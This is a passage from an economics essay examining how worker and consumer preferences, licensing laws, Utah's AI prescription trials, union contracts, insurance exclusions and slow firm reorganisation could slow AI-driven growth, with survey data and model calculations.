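| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is not accurate, capable or reliable enough | 45.0% | 13% |
| AI will take their job | 23.0% | 6% |
| AI lacks human qualities | 16.3% | 5% |

Doubts about quality were nearly three times as common as the feeling that the work needed a human touch. But Shao and colleagues included only tasks that people do on a computer, which leaves out nursing, childcare and sport. The survey also measures what workers want, and customers may not care. A designer who loves drawing logos can keep doing it for money only if clients keep paying for human-drawn logos.

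*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* extends the same kind of question to private life. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults who had used AI each judged nine of 45 possible uses, one from each of nine areas of life. As in the survey of workers, they had to assume that the AI could do the whole task.

| Area of life | Want AI to do none of the task | Want AI to do all of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
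| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Trust in the AI was a much better predictor of how much people wanted it to do than any wish to keep the activity. On five-point scales, people who trusted the AI one point more wanted it to do 0.47 points more of the task, while people who were one point more worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted it to do 0.08 points less. Most reluctance therefore looks like something that experience can change, though people who say they don't trust an AI therapist may also mean that they want a human one.

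The paper's main conclusion is that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". The written answers support this conclusion less firmly than the label suggests. Only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did, while 48.0% asked it to carry out the task itself and 66.2% wanted help or collaboration (the categories overlap). Only people willing to use AI for the task answered the question, so a sample that included unwilling people would probably have been more cautious.

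Much of what people refuse to delegate in private life hardly affects measured growth. GDP is about the same whether someone writes her own birthday messages or has an agent write them. Refusing to delegate paid work affects growth more. The workplace uses in the survey were less popular than travel or communication, with 11.1% of respondents wanting AI to do the entire task.

### What job applicants did when they had a choice

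People don't have to give up anything when they answer a survey, but Jabarian and Henkel studied people with something at stake. They ran a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits call-centre workers in the Philippines for American and European companies. From March to June 2025, the firm randomly assigned 67,056 applications to a human interviewer, an AI that interviewed by phone, or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would decide whether to hire them.

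In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received a job offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there a month later. These figures count everyone assigned to each group, including applicants who hung up on the AI. In the paper's 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after human interviews. In a survey of the firm's recruiters, 61% had predicted that AI interviews would be worse, and only 15% had predicted that they would lead to more job offers.

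The AI interviews covered more topics on average than the human ones, and their transcripts contained more of what recruiters look for. In a follow-up survey, which only 14% of those invited completed, applicants found the AI less natural than human interviewers but were as satisfied overall. Among respondents, 3.30% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by humans.

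When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. This is strong evidence that people don't always want a person for a conversation that matters to them. The figure probably overstates their enthusiasm, though, because the AI phoned anyone who hadn't chosen by a deadline, explained how it worked and asked for a decision. The AI was also available at any time, and Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists convenience among the likely reasons for choosing it, along with a more standardised interview and a belief that AI is fairer. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it.

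More importantly, applicants were choosing who would ask the questions, and a person made the decision in either case. The experiment therefore tests partial delegation, which almost everyone in Friis and Riley's survey accepted. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) comes closer to testing full delegation, because some of the hiring processes it describes to 1,919 participants let the AI decide alone. The employers were imaginary, but participants who thought an employer had less right to decide in the way described were more likely to say they would withdraw (a correlation of −0.46).

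Jabarian and Henkel report that 5% of applicants interviewed by an AI hung up because they were unwilling to talk to one. They risked losing roughly a one-in-ten chance of an offer for a job paying $280 to $435 a month. Among applicants who could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 22% picked the human. A preference for people therefore seems fairly common when acting on it carries no risk and much rarer when it could mean losing a chance at a job, although the two figures come from different groups and some of the 5% may have expected a second chance with a recruiter.

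For customers who pay for a human with money, chess is still the cleanest example.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the interview results come from a single provider, labour market and type of job, which limits how far they apply elsewhere. Call-centre recruiting is also very different from the work of clergy. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

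### Whether 5 to 10% of tasks is a good guess

Erdil and Besiroglu offer no data for their guess that people would value 5 to 10% of today's tasks only if a person did them. In the surveys, people object on principle to AI doing about 12% of occupations, and workers strongly want to keep about 6% of their computer tasks. These figures are close to the guess, but they support it less than they seem to, because neither is a share of output.

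Friis and Riley's 12% gives every occupation equal weight, so judges count as much as childcare workers, who are far more numerous and far worse paid. To turn it into a share of output, we would need to know how many people work in the off-limits jobs, what they earn and how much of their work needs a person.

| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-limits jobs as a share of all pay | 12% | 24% |
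| Part of the work for which people insist on a person | half | all |
| Share of paid work that stays with people | 6% | 24% |
| Rise in output by the formula for F, at σ = 1/3 | 68-fold | 8.5-fold |

The low case allows a therapist to delegate her notes, billing and scheduling. It falls inside Erdil and Besiroglu's range, while the high case is far above it, and we can't tell from the survey which is closer to the truth. The range also assumes that people will come to accept AI in most of the other 30% of occupations, where less than a majority supports using AI even if it is better and cheaper. They may well do so, since respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task, though people who like AI are also more likely to have tried it.

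Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people's preference for human work did not stop growth in the past. World output has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, partly through automation. But machines have mostly taken over work like weaving and digging, where few customers cared who did it. Customers do care in a larger share of the remaining work, so past growth is probably too favourable a guide.

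Which tasks people keep may matter more than how many. Restrepo distinguishes work that growth depends on from work that it can do without. Clergy and therapists mostly serve people directly, so factories and laboratories could keep expanding even if the supply of sermons and therapy never grew. Childcare is more of a concern while parents still have to work, but less so once AI does most other jobs. Fraud examiners are a more worrying case, because banks and insurers rely on their work and respondents objected to AI in that job even where it is capable. People's wish to approve major decisions could also hold back growth, because it applies across nearly every industry.

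### Whether spending on human work would grow with income

People could end up spending most of their money on services performed by humans without buying any more of them. Suppose these services make up 10% of spending today and their quantity never changes, while output of everything else rises by 30% a year. As other things become more plentiful, the price of an hour with a human therapist rises relative to theirs. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for consumer preferences, the size of this effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between human services and everything else.

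| Automated goods compared with today | Share of spending on human services (σ = 0.7) | Growth over the next year (σ = 0.7) | Share of spending on human services (σ = 1/3) | Growth over the next year (σ = 1/3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 10% | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 times | 23% | 22% | 92% | 2% |
| 100 times | 44% | 15% | over 99% | about 0% |
| 1,000 times | 68% | 8% | over 99% | about 0% |

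Growth falls because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If therapy takes half of all spending and therapists provide the same number of hours as last year, half of the economy isn't growing, even if therapists charge more, because a higher price for the same hour counts as inflation.

If σ is above 1, the share of spending on human services falls instead. At σ = 1.5, it falls to 5% by the time automated goods are ten times as plentiful, and growth stays close to 30%, because people mostly switch to the automated goods.

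The table also assumes that nobody moves into human services. If everyone whose work AI takes over did so, there could be ten times as many carers, teachers and performers, which would delay the slowdown. After that, the number of people would limit how much human service anyone could buy.

The formula assumes that someone who becomes twice as rich, at unchanged prices, buys twice as much of everything. If human services are luxuries, that person would spend a larger share of their income on those services, and growth would slow sooner. Rich families do hire nannies, tutors and personal trainers, but this is weak evidence of what they would choose if AI did those jobs equally well. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people with higher incomes wanted slightly more automation, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Time may also limit demand for human services, since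 nobody can fit in more than a few hours a day of therapy, tuition and live music.

None of these surveys measured how much more people would pay for a human than for an equally good AI, or how this premium changes with income. The value of σ for human services is therefore still a guess, as is Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.7.

If σ is low, the slowdown would be real rather than a quirk of the statistics. Erdil and Besiroglu show that in their formula measured output rises exactly in line with consumers' well-being, so slow growth means that people gain little from the extra goods. They suggest two ways growth might still be explosive. AI systems might one day own property and buy things, and they may not care whether a person made them. Chip production, energy use and military strength could also grow explosively while GDP did not. For example, if σ = 1/3, once automated goods are ten times as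 plentiful, the economy makes 30% more of them every year but measured growth is only 2%.

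## Laws, liability and union contracts that keep people in charge

Some customers would accept an AI's work but can't get it, because a rule reserves the task for a person. Licensing laws may require a qualified person to do the work or sign it. Other laws forbid organisations to leave certain decisions to AI alone, and some unions have won contracts that limit automation. Insurers can have a similar effect by refusing to cover losses that AI causes.

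How much a rule like this slows growth depends on how much human work it still requires. In an exchange with Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Davidson said he expected AI to do most of the work in some professions while qualified people "just give the legal stamp of approval". An approval that takes ten seconds would barely slow the work, but a professional whose career depends on being right may spend an hour on it.

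### Who signs for a scan

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology. Nearly all of them assist a radiologist by moving urgent scans up the queue, marking suspicious spots or measuring tumours, and the radiologist still reads the images and signs the report. Federal rules require a qualified physician to read mammograms.

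Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays separately for taking a scan and for a physician's signed interpretation of it. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would normally lose the second payment.

A patient whose cancer was missed can sue the radiologist who signed the report, and often the hospital. She can also try to sue the software company, but a company that sells an aid can argue that the radiologist made the decision. A radiologist who uses AI therefore has good reason to read scans as carefully as before, which uses up much of the time the AI could save.

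In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides by itself whether the patient should see a specialist. Clinics later got a billing code for the test, and the manufacturer accepted liability for wrong results. These three steps let clinics fully delegate the reading, but hardly anyone has taken them for ordinary scans.

Partial delegation can still save a lot of time. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In a trial with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to decide which mammograms needed only one reader and to help the readers. The number of readings fell by 44%, and the radiologists found at least as many cancers. But if one person still has to read every mammogram, the saving can't exceed 50%.

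### Utah's prescription trial

State and federal laws in the United States limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. In January 2026, Utah made an exception for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for companies testing AI. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms, and the published version is still labeled a draft.

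A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The AI looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks her about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It could originally renew 192 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants.

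Doctors check less as the trial goes on. Another Utah trial, by Nolla Health, follows the same pattern for acne creams and gels. It began on 5 October 2026 and goes further than Doctronic's because the AI writes first prescriptions as well as renewals, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| Doctor's review | Doctronic | Nolla |
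| --- | --- | --- |
| Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% |

The middle stage saves patients a wait but saves doctors little time, since they still review every case. Doctors save time mostly in the last stage. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that, in the first results, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. If that pattern continued, doctors in the last stage would still see about a third of all requests, counting the monthly sample. They could handle about three times as many renewals as before, or fewer if the cases passed to them take longer than average.

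The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the rest. They also judged the AI overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Without prior review, the AI would have renewed about one request in 15 that a doctor would have held back. How much this matters depends on what doctors do now. Doctronic's proposal claims that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, some of them would miss the same problems.

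The trial is too small to reveal rare harms. If none of 1,250 patients had a serious injury, the rule of three would imply only that such injuries occur in fewer than about one patient in 400. If a blood thinner renewed in error caused a dangerous bleed in one patient in 2,000, the trial would probably reach its last stage without such a bleed occurring.

Progress has also been slower than the company hoped. About three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to approve every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either. In July, the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. In October, nine months into a 12-month agreement, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már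 gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) ("AI can now prescribe medicine too, but where is the doctor?").

### Whose name is on the prescription

A prescription renewal can carry a doctor's name even if no doctor reviewed it. In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah promises not to discipline a doctor whose only role is to be the "named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient. HealthDay reports that Nolla's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name, though no person writes them. In both cases, the name remains as a formality, much as Davidson expected.

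Utah has waived its own power to punish, but an injured patient can still sue Doctronic and could probably sue the named doctor as well. In Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, asks who would be liable for a bad refill. Courts haven't settled how to divide the blame between a company and a doctor who never saw the case.

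The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal. It kept the trial going but dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its own launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, so the profession gained a say in the trials even though it couldn't stop them.

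Loss of income explains only some of the opposition. Doctronic says prescription renewals are mostly a burden to doctors, and the American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, worried more about a "slippery slope" from renewals to diagnostic tests. Lost income matters more in acne treatment. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300.

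Utah announced Nolla's trial together with two others. August AI will renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic floor exercise plans, with licensed reviewers at the start, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two established hospital groups, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

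Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licences for AI medical services. The federal government could still intervene, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Since August 2025, by contrast, Illinois law has barred AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law applies however good the AI becomes and includes no trial stage after which therapists could delegate more to it.

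| | Mammograms in the US | Doctronic's renewals in Utah | Therapy in Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What AI may do | Sort the queue, mark suspicious areas | Question the patient and recommend renewal; later, renew alone | Office work, notes, draft plans |
| Who must approve | A physician who reads each one | A doctor, for every renewal so far | A licensed therapist, who conducts the therapy |
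| Who earns the fee | The radiologist, for the reading | Doctronic, not the patient's own doctor | The therapist |
| Whom a patient can sue | Radiologist, hospital, perhaps the software company | Doctronic, probably also the named doctor | The therapist |

### Bans on decisions by AI alone

Licensing laws reserve some work for members of a profession. Some newer laws require only that a person, licensed or not, take part in decisions that could seriously harm someone.

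The European Union's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so one overseer could be responsible for thousands.

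These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems for uses such as hiring and credit now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

Since 2018, an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has given people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that an automatic credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score recommends.

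In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone, less than a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Since January 2025, the state has also required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

The two Californian rules require very different amounts of human time. A manager who dismisses three people a year, at two hours per decision, spends six hours. An insurer that reviews a million claims and spends ten minutes on each of the 100,000 it wants to refuse needs about 17,000 hours, or roughly nine full-time reviewers, which is still a small cost for a large insurer. Laws like these would restrict growth much more if they covered routine decisions, such as which invoice to pay or which patient to see next.

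### Union contracts

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation. In February 2025 its members ratified a contract that runs until 30 September 2030. The contract lets port employers delegate work to machines only partially. They may add semi-automated equipment if they provide guarantees that protect jobs, but they may not introduce fully automated equipment, which works without any person.

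Automated container terminals have existed since at least 1993, when Rotterdam opened one. But the union contract may reduce productivity less than it seems to, because studies disagree on whether automated terminals are more productive than ordinary ones.

Contracts like this can last long after the work has disappeared. Under a 1937 agreement, American railways kept firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend. Federal arbitrators did not let the railways remove most of them from freight trains until the 1960s. But employers can also pay to end such restrictions. In 1960, West Coast port employers paid into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages, and in return the dockworkers' union accepted new machinery.

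The more an employer gains from automation, the more it can offer for the right to automate. If an agent saves a firm $60,000 a year for each worker it replaces, the firm could pay each displaced worker $30,000 a year and keep half the savings. A union that cares mainly about its members' income should eventually accept such an offer, but one that wants to preserve jobs for the next generation, or to preserve the union itself, may refuse.

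### Losses that insurers won't cover

A firm is generally responsible for what its AI does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was a few hundred dollars, but a similar mistake about a building's foundations or a company's tax could cost millions.

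Firms usually insure against mistakes on that scale, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has broader wording for some professional and management policies that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI.

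If a firm's insurance excludes losses from AI, the firm can still delegate tasks to AI but bears any such loss itself. A large bank may be able to absorb the loss, but a five-person accounting practice can't. Some clients also insist that their accountants or engineers carry insurance, so a small firm can lose a contract because of an exclusion. Even if the firm keeps a person involved in the work, it might lose its cover under the broadest exclusions just for using AI to help.

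This is probably the weakest of the four obstacles. Insurers that learn to price the risk can take business from those that refuse to cover it, and some are already trying. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. Cover will probably come first for frequent tasks whose failures cause small losses, because records of their failures build up fastest.

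### Can the rules hold against large gains?

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay AI's effects but is unlikely to block explosive growth. They argue that few governments would give up economic gains worth several times their output, especially when a rival might turn the same technology into military power. Training AI also gets cheaper as software and chips improve, so enforcing restrictions on it would take more and more surveillance. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has failed to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

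Their historical example is Britain, which began restricting the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers in the 1780s to keep its industrial technology to itself. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s, when other countries were already industrialising.

That example is about keeping a technology from foreigners, though, while most of the rules above limit the use of technology at home. It is much easier to stop a hospital from letting software sign prescriptions than to stop someone from carrying a blueprint across the Channel, because the hospital has a known address, needs a licence, and depends on insurers who can refuse to pay. A closer British precedent is the law of 1865 that required a person carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Parliament relaxed the law in 1878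 but didn't exempt light vehicles from needing a person to walk ahead until 1896. The paid monitor that Minneapolis councillors wanted in every robotaxi would have worked similarly.

American regulators licensed no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from more than 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. Regulation was partly responsible, along with rising construction costs and cheap gas. Erdil and Besiroglu reject the comparison with AI because they think AI is worth far more than nuclear energy. That is true of AI as a whole, but legislators usually vote on narrower matters, such as acne creams or port cranes, each worth much less than a reactor programme.

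Occupational licences have also lasted. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) estimated that the share of American workers who needed a government licence rose from under 5% in the early 1950s to 29% in 2008, though the share is nearer a fifth in official surveys. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found that states had removed a licence requirement only eight times in 40 years. If the law permanently reserved half the work of a fifth of all workers, f would be about 10% from licensing alone. At σ = 1/3, output could still rise 32-fold.

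Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) doubts that the prospect of large gains will overcome resistance to AI. He expects displaced doctors and lawyers to try to stop AI services, and public-sector unions to prevent governments from replacing their staff. If the law requires professionals to keep doing some part of the work, that part becomes a bottleneck. His strongest evidence is that most people live in countries where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the richest economies, and in some cases 100 times lower, although the technology to do better already exists. He blames this largely on bad government. By this measure, countries have for decades forgone gains as large as those expected from AI.

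Davidson conceded that politics could cause long delays but not that it could prevent explosive growth permanently. If a single region let AI and robots automate its economy, he argued, others would copy it or become a small part of the world economy. Utah is a modest test of this. Its trials have attracted more companies and two hospital groups within a year, and other states are experimenting too. But doctors in Utah still approve Doctronic's renewals, and cheaper prescriptions won't make the state rich enough to pressure others into following it.

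The mechanism would also take time. If a region with 1% of world output grew at 30% a year and the rest of the world at 3%, the region would need about 20 years to reach half of world output, and world growth would then be about 16%. A region that started with 10% would need a little over nine years. Other countries might copy it sooner, but the region would also have to be able to buy chips, energy and materials from countries with more restrictive rules.

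The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) accepts that growth might overcome such rules, but only if institutions changed radically. It argues that people who forecast explosive growth are implicitly forecasting regime change and large violations of property rights.

The rules don't have to last forever to prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades, which is a demanding test. A 32-fold rise in output over 13 years means growth of 30% a year, but only 15% if licences, contracts and legal disputes stretch the rise over 25 years. That is still about five times the rate since 1900. If governments removed the rules all at once, though, the delayed gains could arrive in a surge.

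How easily this could happen depends on who has to agree:

| Obstacle | How it could end |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors' review of renewals in Utah | The state lets the trial move to its next stage |
| Illinois's therapy law | The legislature changes it |
| EU oversight duties | The EU's Parliament and member states amend the Act |
| Ban on full automation in East and Gulf coast ports | It expires in September 2030, or employers buy it out sooner |
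| Insurers' exclusions | Another insurer offers cover |

### When slow adoption is the better policy

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue that delaying adoption can be the better policy when a technology might do serious harm and society needs time to find out. In their model, a new technology makes firms more productive but may cause a disaster, and industries that have adopted it can't all switch back quickly. The best policy is usually to adopt slowly at first and speed up as years pass without a disaster.

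For example, suppose that delegating all of a country's prescriptions to AI would save $10 billion a year, but there is a 10% chance that the AI has a hidden flaw that would cause $150 billion of harm before being discovered a year later. Delegating everything in the first year would save $10 billion and cause $15 billion of harm on average, for an expected loss of $5 billion. A trial with 1% of prescriptions would have an expected loss of $50 million, and if no flaw appeared, the country could delegate the rest a year later.

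A more powerful technology can justify more caution. If both the savings and the harm were twice as large, the expected loss from full use in the first year would rise to $10 billion. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth can make slower adoption optimal. Erdil and Besiroglu argue the opposite, that larger gains make restrictions harder to justify.

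In the model, firms also adopt AI too fast if other people bear part of the harm. Liability and insurance can partly correct both this and too little checking. If insurers exclude AI from cover, that may then be a useful warning that nobody yet knows how often the AI fails.

The argument assumes that time brings information, which is doubtful for rare harms because they show up only after many uses. A ban on AI therapy prevents its harms but also keeps anyone in the state from learning how common they would be. Utah's staged trial provides better evidence, but for rare harms a larger trial with continued review would be safer than a small one after which doctors quickly stop checking.

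Delaying adoption can also harm patients. All but five of Utah's counties had a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county when Doctronic applied, according to the company's proposal. A patient who can't renew a blood pressure prescription in time may have a stroke that nobody attributes to regulation. Whether slow adoption is justified depends on how the risks of delay compare with the risks of using AI, and neither Utah nor Illinois has measured them.

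## How firms reorganise work, and how competition pushes them

A firm that wants to delegate, and faces no rule against it, may still gain little from an AI agent at first. Suppose an accounting firm takes 20 working days to finish a client's accounts. Preparing them takes one day, and for the other 19 the file waits for missing receipts, a manager's answers and the partner who signs accounts on Fridays. An agent that prepares the accounts in ten minutes cuts the process to 19 days. It also frees a day of an accountant's time, but output per worker rises only if the firm finds more clients or employs fewer accountants.

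To gain more, the firm has to reorganise its work to suit the agent. Receipts have to arrive in a form the agent can use. Deloitte, a consulting firm that sells help with such projects, reports that most company data isn't organised for agents that have to understand the business and make decisions. The firm also has to decide which accounts the agent may open and which entries it may post. The juniors who used to prepare accounts need other work, and their managers have to learn to supervise agents. Some of those managers hold their positions because of the size of the teams that would shrink.

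### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Factories went through a similar change a century ago. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Edison's first public power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't reach half until about 1920.

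In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand along the shafts, and the whole system turned even when only one machine was working. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but did not change how work was organised. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order in which materials moved through the factory, and stop one for repairs without stopping the others.

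Reorganising a factory around electric motors often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to pull it down. Fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway moved first. Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and the economist Paul David attributed roughly half of that increase to electric motors.

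Reorganisation explains only part of the delay in adopting electricity. Electricity was expensive at first, so factory owners also waited for it to become better and cheaper, much as firms now wait for AI that makes fewer mistakes.

A firm can take decades to automate one task. By the early 1890s, inventors had built a mechanical switch that could replace telephone operators, but the telephone company AT&T began installing such switches only in 1919 and finished in 1978. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that nearly every other part of the business depended on the operators, so AT&T had to adapt those parts too. At first, the switches also paid for themselves only in large markets.

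### How long technologies take to arrive

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag ranged from about a century for steamships to under a decade for the internet, and was generally shorter for newer technologies.

The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI. It includes many poor countries, which adopted technologies late, so it overstates the delay in the United States. It also measures when a country first used a technology, and common use came later. By the measure of first use, AI has already arrived nearly everywhere, since in most countries anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot.

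Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. If AI follows this pattern, the slow part will be moving from giving every worker a chatbot to delegating work to AI.

### Why productivity can fall first

When firms adopt a major technology, measured productivity usually dips before it rises. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in a 2021 paper. Adopting firms spend heavily on new processes, training and software, and statisticians don't count most of this spending as investment.

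Suppose ten people at a firm each produce 100 units a year. Two of them spend two years rebuilding the firm's processes around AI, after which all ten produce 130 units each.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People serving clients | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Measured output per worker | 100 | 80 | 130 |
| Output per worker if rebuilding counts as output | 100 | 100 | 130 |

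Official figures would show a fall of 20% followed by a rise of more than 60%, although the firm gained 30% overall. The early figures understate the firm's progress and the later ones overstate it, so a sudden jump in productivity can partly reflect the end of a dip.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports that when Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson allowed for the hidden investment, American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. That was before generative AI, so most of the investment related to earlier technology.

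### The dip in firms that use AI

The most detailed evidence comes from American factories between 2017 and 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and a colleague (2025), uses Census Bureau surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Plants whose use of AI was one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive than similar plants, after allowing for the labour and capital they used.

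A second method gave a loss of about 44%, but it applies to plants whose adoption depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical. The size of the loss is also less certain than its direction, as the estimate was around 60 percentage points in the earlier version that MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* summarises.

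The dip in these factories was not just a measurement error. Stocks of half-finished goods grew, and plants bought robots and cut staff. Older plants also stopped using management routines that had worked, such as tracking production targets, which accounts for roughly half of their loss.

Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, those with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2% more growth in output per worker over the four years. However, this comparison covers only plants that survived. It leaves out any that failed because AI disrupted their work, so it overstates the growth a manager should expect from adopting.

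All this concerns AI from before ChatGPT that predicts machine failures or spots defects. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, tracked listed companies around the world before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They used a language model to find companies whose executives or analysts repeatedly discussed the company's own use of AI on investor calls. They then matched 1,296 of these adopters with similar non-adopters in the same sector.

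| Effect on adopters' yearly growth (percentage points) | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
| Employees | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |

Rice and Guerrini see the early phase of a J-curve in the first column and perhaps the start of its upswing in the second. Better AI could also explain the change, since more useful models would have helped adopters after 2022 even if their earlier investment hadn't paid off. Nearly half of the rise in revenue per employee also comes from slower growth in staff rather than higher sales.

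Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for a J-curve in profit margins instead. They used a language model to score, from annual reports, how deeply large American companies had built AI into their work. Outside the technology sector, margins were 2.7 points lower when a company was piloting AI than when it had not adopted it, and 12.6 points higher once AI was part of nearly everything it did. But the top group has only 19 cases, and the dip is no longer statistically significant when each company is compared with others in its sector in the same year. Yu and colleagues found no difference in revenue per employee at any stage and warn that their results are correlations.

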